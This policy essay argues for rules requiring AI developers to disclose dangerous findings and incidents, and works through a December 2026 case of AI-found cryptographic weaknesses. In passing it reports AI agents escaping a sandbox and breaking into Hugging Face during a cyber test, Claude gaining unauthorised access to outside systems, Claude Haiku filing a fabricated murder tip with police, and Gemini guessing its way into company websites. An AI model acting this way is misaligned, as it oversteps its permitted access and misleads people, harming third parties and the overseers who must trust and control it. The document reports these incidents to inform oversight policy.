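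Officials also have to avoid punishing developers for testing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts told the company to preserve its records and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all such internal evaluations until it could show that it ran them safely. They had good reason to worry, because containment had failed. But developers use these tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, so any halt should be short, and officials should specify exactly what the developer must fix before resuming.

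### Three late or disputed disclosures

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Google said that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

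No law then in force required the card. If Google did the same now with a model large enough to count as a frontier model, it would probably breach California's SB 53, which requires the report by the day of release. SB 53 exempts access that is mainly for evaluating a model, but it would be hard to argue that this covers a chatbot open to the public. Google's fuller technical report later stated that the model had passed an early-warning mark for one of the company's cyber thresholds. If a rule had required notice within 72 hours of the first credible evidence, Google would have had to notify officials of that result, whatever it called the release.

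The second dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026 and rated "high" for cyber risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, in models with that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the company did not appear to have put them in place, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so OpenAI would have violated the law if the group is right.

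OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on proxies. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks without help. California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

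OpenAI disclosed the "high" rating itself, so it is not accused of hiding a finding. But the dispute shows that when a safeguard applies only to models with a proven ability, a developer without a good test for that ability can skip the safeguard. Where there is positive evidence of the ability, as the Midas Project says there was here, the rule should treat the lack of a definitive test as a reason for the developer to report that it cannot rule the ability out.

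Making frameworks binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. Google DeepMind only aimed to share information in some cases, and the institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking such a promise if it is in its framework, so a company can avoid that risk by promising nothing. Giving all companies the same duty to disclose would remove that advantage.

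The third case was an incident rather than a capability finding. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18, 2026, the model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, and the site marked the tip as spam. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

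Anthropic discovered its model's fake murder tip on September 28 and told the Philadelphia police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic's account gives October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

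total delay = 72 days to discover + 9 days to report = 81 days

None of the three state laws would have required a report, even if all of them had been in force, because nobody was killed or injured and the model misled the police rather than its developer. The EU's deadlines for serious incidents would probably not have applied either. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have shortened the delay only from 81 days to 75. Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests better to avoid the 72 days before discovery. The company said it told the police once its technical review was complete, and a provisional notice would have let it do so earlier.

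### Penalties compared with revenues

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of just over $500 million a year, so $1 million is about 0.2% of its annual revenue, or 17 to 18 hours' worth. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in 26 minutes.

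A fine deters hiding only if

fine > cost of reporting / chance of being caught

In the earlier example, this is $40 million / 0.2 = $200 million, far above any state maximum for a single violation. The EU can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the $20 billion company, the limit would be $600 million. A state could copy the percentage, or it could count each day of concealment as a separate violation, so that 200 days at $1 million a day would bring a $200 million fine.

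The higher fine should apply only to deliberate concealment, false statements and skipped tests. A large fine for an honest mistake in a notice would make developers delay reporting until they were certain. Companies have other reasons to comply, including their reputations and their relations with government customers, but these matter only if somebody finds out that a company broke the rules.

### Protecting people who speak up

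Employees are often the only people who know that a developer has hidden a result. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee in California is protected when they tell the authorities about something they have reasonable cause to believe broke the law. Reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk is protected even if the company has broken no law, but only for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

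Hiding a dangerous capability finding is often not a violation today, because no state law requires the developer to report it promptly. An employee worried about the hospital result would also struggle to call it a catastrophic risk, because it probably falls outside the state laws' definition. A duty to report findings would help with both problems by making it illegal to hide one, so any employee in California could safely report it to the Attorney General.

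| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a catastrophic risk without a legal violation | Employees responsible for incident risk | Employees and contractors, under a general law on public dangers | Employees responsible for incident risk |
| Anonymous channel inside large developers | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to the board | Not in the AI act | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to officers and directors |

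California's law doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, or contractors, whom developers often hire for red-teaming. A rule should cover both, because an evaluator that reports a client may lose access to the client's next model. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which the smallest company that counts as a large developer under the law earns in about ten minutes. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, and LawAI expects those lawsuits to deter companies more than the fine.

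In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The researchers denied mishandling information and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "significant breach of trust", not for raising concerns.

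The public evidence does not show who is right. But SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list outside safety organisations. That limit is reasonable for details that could help someone misuse a model, as long as the official channel works. The coordinator should therefore accept reports directly from employees, contractors and evaluators, and tell each of them whether it has acted.

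### Signs that the rule is failing

An overseer cannot count the findings that developers never made or never reported, but it can watch for signs of them.

| Measure | Example | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from test to report, using the dated log | Five reports took 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40 days | A few very long delays, which the median of 3 days hides | An early result looked harmless until a later test |
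| Share of reports later amended | 6 of 24, or 25% | All six amendments made the finding more serious | The developer kept testing |
| Findings first learned from outsiders | 4 of 10 | The share rises | Outside testers got better access |
| Scores close to the alert mark | 9 of 10 were just below it | Developers stop testing before they reach the mark | Low scores are simply more common |
| Hours of elicitation for each model | 300 last year, 120 this year | Effort falls while models improve | Better tools save time |
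| Developers reporting nothing | None in a year, when similar companies average four | The developer is not looking, or is hiding results | Its models are weaker |

Some of these patterns are unlikely to arise by chance. If amendments were equally likely to make a finding more or less serious, all six would go in the worrying direction 1.6% of the time. If scores near the mark were equally likely to fall above or below it, at least nine of ten would fall below it about 1% of the time. A developer that should average four reports a year would send none in about 2% of years. An overseer should treat such results as a reason to repeat a test, not as proof of cheating.

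A high amendment rate can be a good sign, since a company that never looks again after reporting will have nothing to amend. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the company had missed when it searched about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic found the incident while gathering material for METR, then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

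Developers have a harder time explaining away incidents that outsiders discover. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, and that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Bot Mutiny notes that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached the company. Google says the model stopped each time.

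Overseers can estimate how many findings are missing from developers' reports by checking how many of outsiders' discoveries appear in them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If developers report 20 findings in a year, and outside testers working independently make ten, six of which are among the 20, that would suggest developers reported about 60% of roughly 33 findings, leaving about 13 missing.

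estimated total = 20 × 10 / 6 ≈ 33

By this estimate, developers reported about 60% of the findings that existed. The true share is probably lower, because both groups tend to find the same obvious capabilities and miss the same obscure ones. The estimate is also very rough, because it rests on only six overlaps. It would still be more informative than the number of reports alone, which can fall because models have become safer or because developers have stopped looking.

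## A worked case: the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government privately, although no law seems to have required it. The case tests almost every part of a disclosure rule, because the danger could be serious, nobody can patch the weaknesses quickly, and the companies have kept most of the details secret.

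Cryptography keeps messages secret (encryption) and proves who sent them (digital signatures). Much of the internet relies on two families of methods, RSA and elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, but nobody has built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, has published "post-quantum" standards designed to resist such a machine. Some of them use a different kind of mathematics, based on lattices.

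### From private reports to public statements

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and tell the US government |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes separate research on a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography |
| December 2 | The NSA tells operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Three US agencies and eight technology companies issue statements |
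| December 3 | Britain confirms that the discovery is real, and NIST calls for a faster transition |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings behind the US warning were theirs |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA may restrict AI research on cryptography |

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them for anyone to check. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. Outside cryptographers soon judged the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

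Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, supported the government's advice in two sentences and mentioned no discovery.

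On December 2, after the lattice research, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The next day its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the US warning concerned a different discovery, which was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. In a notice after the US warning, the NCSC called for "urgent action" but pointed to its existing timetables.

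By December 5, the public knew that the weaknesses existed, that they lay in the underlying mathematics, that they did not affect the post-quantum standards, and that organisations should move to those standards sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, or how much of the work the models had done.

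### Why the official messages seemed to conflict

The NSA used the phrase "significant threat" in its own notice on December 2. Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the three agencies' statement, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). But in the passage that Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes, the phrase refers to the discoveries together with the existing danger from quantum computers.

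Both messages can be true. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the means, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today still endangers secrets that must be kept for years. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record in 2029 that must stay private until 2049. Anyone who copies it and can break the encryption before then can read it. If the hospital switches to stronger encryption in 2027 instead of 2030, it protects three more years of records. Neither the NSA nor the joint agencies explained in their main messages that a repair can be urgent even when the danger is not immediate.

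The lattice research added to the confusion. On Monday, Anthropic published findings that slightly weakened the case for confidence in some of the new standards, and on Wednesday, December 2, the government told everyone to adopt the new standards faster. Readers could easily think that the two announcements concerned the same discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the process "messy and confusing". One sentence that day saying that the findings were unrelated would have prevented much of the confusion without helping an attacker. Whitehouse said so a day later, and the companies did two days after that.

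### How outsiders filled the gaps

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of the competing interpretations. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, called the matter serious and advised people to assume it affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. It can mean that an attack is faster than it should be, even if it is impractical to carry out.

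The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove certain methods. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this that the secret discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say anyone had weakened the listed methods, none of which it approves for classified systems anyway. The guidance partly revealed what officials wanted to hide if Valsorda is right, and sent people looking for the wrong thing if he is not. Someone with no access to the secret should have tried to guess it from the guidance before the NSA published it.

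### Which effects came from the disclosure

| Effect | Link to the disclosure | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies fell | Investors were reacting to the warnings, and bitcoin's signatures rely on elliptic curves | Rumours about AI and encryption, and the lattice research, came first |
| Google and Mozilla sped up their migration | Reuters reports that the announcement prompted it | Concern about quantum computers was already growing |
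| Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration to the first half of 2027 | They announced it with the findings | They already knew about the weaknesses and had reason to hurry |
| Federal agencies face pressure to migrate faster | Officials called for speed on December 2 and 3 | An order in June had set deadlines from 2030 to 2035, and another deadline was due on January 1 |
| AI companies paused cryptography research | None | The pauses began before the public warning |

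The evidence on cryptocurrencies is suggestive but incomplete. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while cybersecurity stocks rose sharply. It also describes rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. These rumours peaked before the official warning, so some investors may already have been nervous. Around the December 5 statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, or about 3%, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. The companies had not said whether the weaknesses affected elliptic curves, which was the main question for bitcoin's owners. A price movement over a few hours could also have had another cause.

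The disclosure clearly affected what organisations announced, but its effect on the migration work is harder to measure. President Trump's June order already required agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. Otto (2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*) notes that operators of national security systems also faced a January 1 deadline. On December 3, NIST (2026) said organisations should "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, and Soghoian reports that it will soon bring forward the dates for retiring older methods. How far the new dates move from the June ones will be a better measure of the warning's effect than the number of companies that promised to move faster.

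### What existing law required

There is no public evidence that any law required the private reports or the December statements. California's SB 53, the only state law then in force, did not require an incident report, because there was no known harm, or a transparency report, because the models were unreleased. The companies could also have left the finding out of their confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

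In the EU, no Model Report was due for unreleased models, and nobody has published evidence of attacks that would trigger the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting duty. In Washington, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded to the December 5 statement by pointing to the companies' commitments in the voluntary White House Accord.

### The trigger and the missing dates

Under the proposed rule, each company would have had 72 hours from its first credible evidence to notify the coordinator. That period might have started when a researcher recorded that the model's argument seemed to work, even if checking the mathematics took weeks. The companies say they reported "promptly", but without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot tell whether that means three days or three months.

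The research pauses only hint at when the government learned of the weaknesses. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, Anthropic has held back AI-powered cryptography work since October and Google since November, both at the NSA's request. If Anthropic's pause followed its report, the government knew at least 32 days before the public warning, and perhaps more than 62. But the NSA could have asked for the pause as a precaution, or because of the lattice research.

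The dates also determine whether officials published soon enough. The table uses three invented discovery dates, each consistent with "recent months", and for each assumes a notice on the last permitted day.

| First credible evidence | Notice due | Wait from notice to the December 2 warning | Redacted report due after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3 | August 6 | 118 days | November 4, 2026 |
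| September 14 | September 17 | 76 days | December 16, 2026 |
| October 12 | October 15 | 48 days | January 13, 2027 |

In the first case, the report was a month late by December 5 unless an official had granted an extension. In the other two, it was not yet due. The December 5 statement would not count as the report in any of the three cases, because it contains almost none of the evidence an overseer needs.

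Exact dates could help rivals work out which model made the discovery and how long the work took. The companies could avoid this by publishing only the number of days between finding a weakness and giving notice of it. A coordinator could also publish a hash of each report when it arrived.

### Who should have heard first

The known recipients were the US government, the NCSC and at least one company, Cloudflare. The disclosing companies have not said which agency they told first. Soghoian notes that NIST seemed to address only the lattice research when it expressed confidence in its standards, so the public cannot tell how much NIST knew about the secret findings. Under the proposed rule, a civilian body such as CAISI, which is part of NIST, would have heard first and then consulted the NSA.

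The order matters because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, but an agency using a weakness would have a reason to delay a warning. But few organisations are better qualified to judge the findings, and even Soghoian, a critic, says the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information.

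Reuters reports that the NSA has proposed a "first look" at significant AI code-breaking results and security clearances for people who do sensitive work in the field. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But clearances could prevent foreign cryptographers from reading their own results, and they would not apply to laboratories abroad. A reporting duty would inform officials early without requiring them to control the research.

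Defenders could also have heard earlier, because the replacement standards existed before the companies found the weaknesses. The coordinator could have alerted the makers of browsers, operating systems and banking software as soon as experts had checked the results. It may have done so privately, since Cloudflare had a briefing, but nobody has published a list of recipients. Anyone who heard before December 2 could have profited from the fall in cryptocurrencies or the rise in cybersecurity stocks. No public evidence shows that anyone did, but the rule's ban on trading would have covered everyone who heard early.

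### When to publish, and what to leave out

A 90-day embargo would end before the repair was complete. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems, and the government gave its agencies until 2035. But officials cannot secretly tell every bank, hospital and software maker. The rule's early warning and day-90 report therefore suit this case, as long as officials can withhold the dangerous details for longer.

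| Item | What the companies and officials did | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the weaknesses, and the remedy | Published | The same |
| Methods | Withheld | Withhold from the public, but give the full text to the coordinator and named testers |
| Affected algorithms | Withheld | Tell makers of affected products, and have an official review public secrecy after six months |
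| Severity | Said there was no immediate threat | Add a safe estimate of how far anyone is from a practical attack |
| Discovery dates | Withheld | Give the dates to the coordinator, and publish the number of days before notice |
| The models' part in the work | Said researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models | State how much experts helped, and whether released models can do the same |

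The hardest redaction decision is whether to name the affected algorithms. Naming one would tell attackers where to search. The general remedy is the same for RSA and elliptic curves, so operators can start upgrading without knowing which is affected. But a company with 5,000 systems to upgrade has to choose which to do first, and without the name it may start with the wrong ones.

The last row matters because new cryptography removes the weaknesses but not the models' ability to help find others. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to commercial and internal ones. They do not say whether a customer could already repeat the discovery with a released model. The restricted report should cover that first, because the answer determines how soon someone else could find the same weakness.

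A single public notice on December 2 could have read as follows. Its outside check, reporting times, estimate of at least a year and review date are invented.

> Two American AI developers have found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Independent cryptographers have checked the results. We know of no practical attack, and we think one is at least a year away. Both developers told the government within 72 hours of their first credible evidence. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice research published on Monday. Operators should first protect information that must stay secret for many years. We are withholding the algorithms and methods because they would help attackers. An official will review that decision on June 2, 2027.

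If officials had no honest basis for the estimate of a year, they should have said so, since Prince, Joyce and others were already telling the public how urgent they thought the problem was.

### Did the secrecy buy time?

The case for withholding the methods is strong. A published mathematical attack cannot be withdrawn, and the systems at risk will take years to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and publishing the methods would have used up much of that time. The warning also reached people who could act on it, and Google and Mozilla sped up within days without needing to know how the attack worked.

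Soghoian argues that the silence left the public, security experts and policymakers to rely on fragments that might be wrong. Panic could lead companies to rush an upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. Outside cryptographers assessed the openly published lattice research within days, which shows how quickly publication can settle such questions. But publishing the other findings the same way would have been far riskier, because the lattice attack was theoretical and concerned standards that organisations are only beginning to adopt.

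Keeping the methods secret was therefore probably right, but secrecy about severity and promptness was harder to justify. A few independent cryptographers could have read the full results and told the public how worried to be. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret. The rule would have allowed some of them to publish a short, agreed judgement.

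The secrecy is useful only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the same few months, which suggests that other capable laboratories could too. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If the findings date from early October, a laboratory 90 days behind could have a model able to repeat them in early January, months before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting themselves. That laboratory might still look in the wrong place or lack experts to guide the work, but defenders should not plan on the secret lasting until mid-2027.
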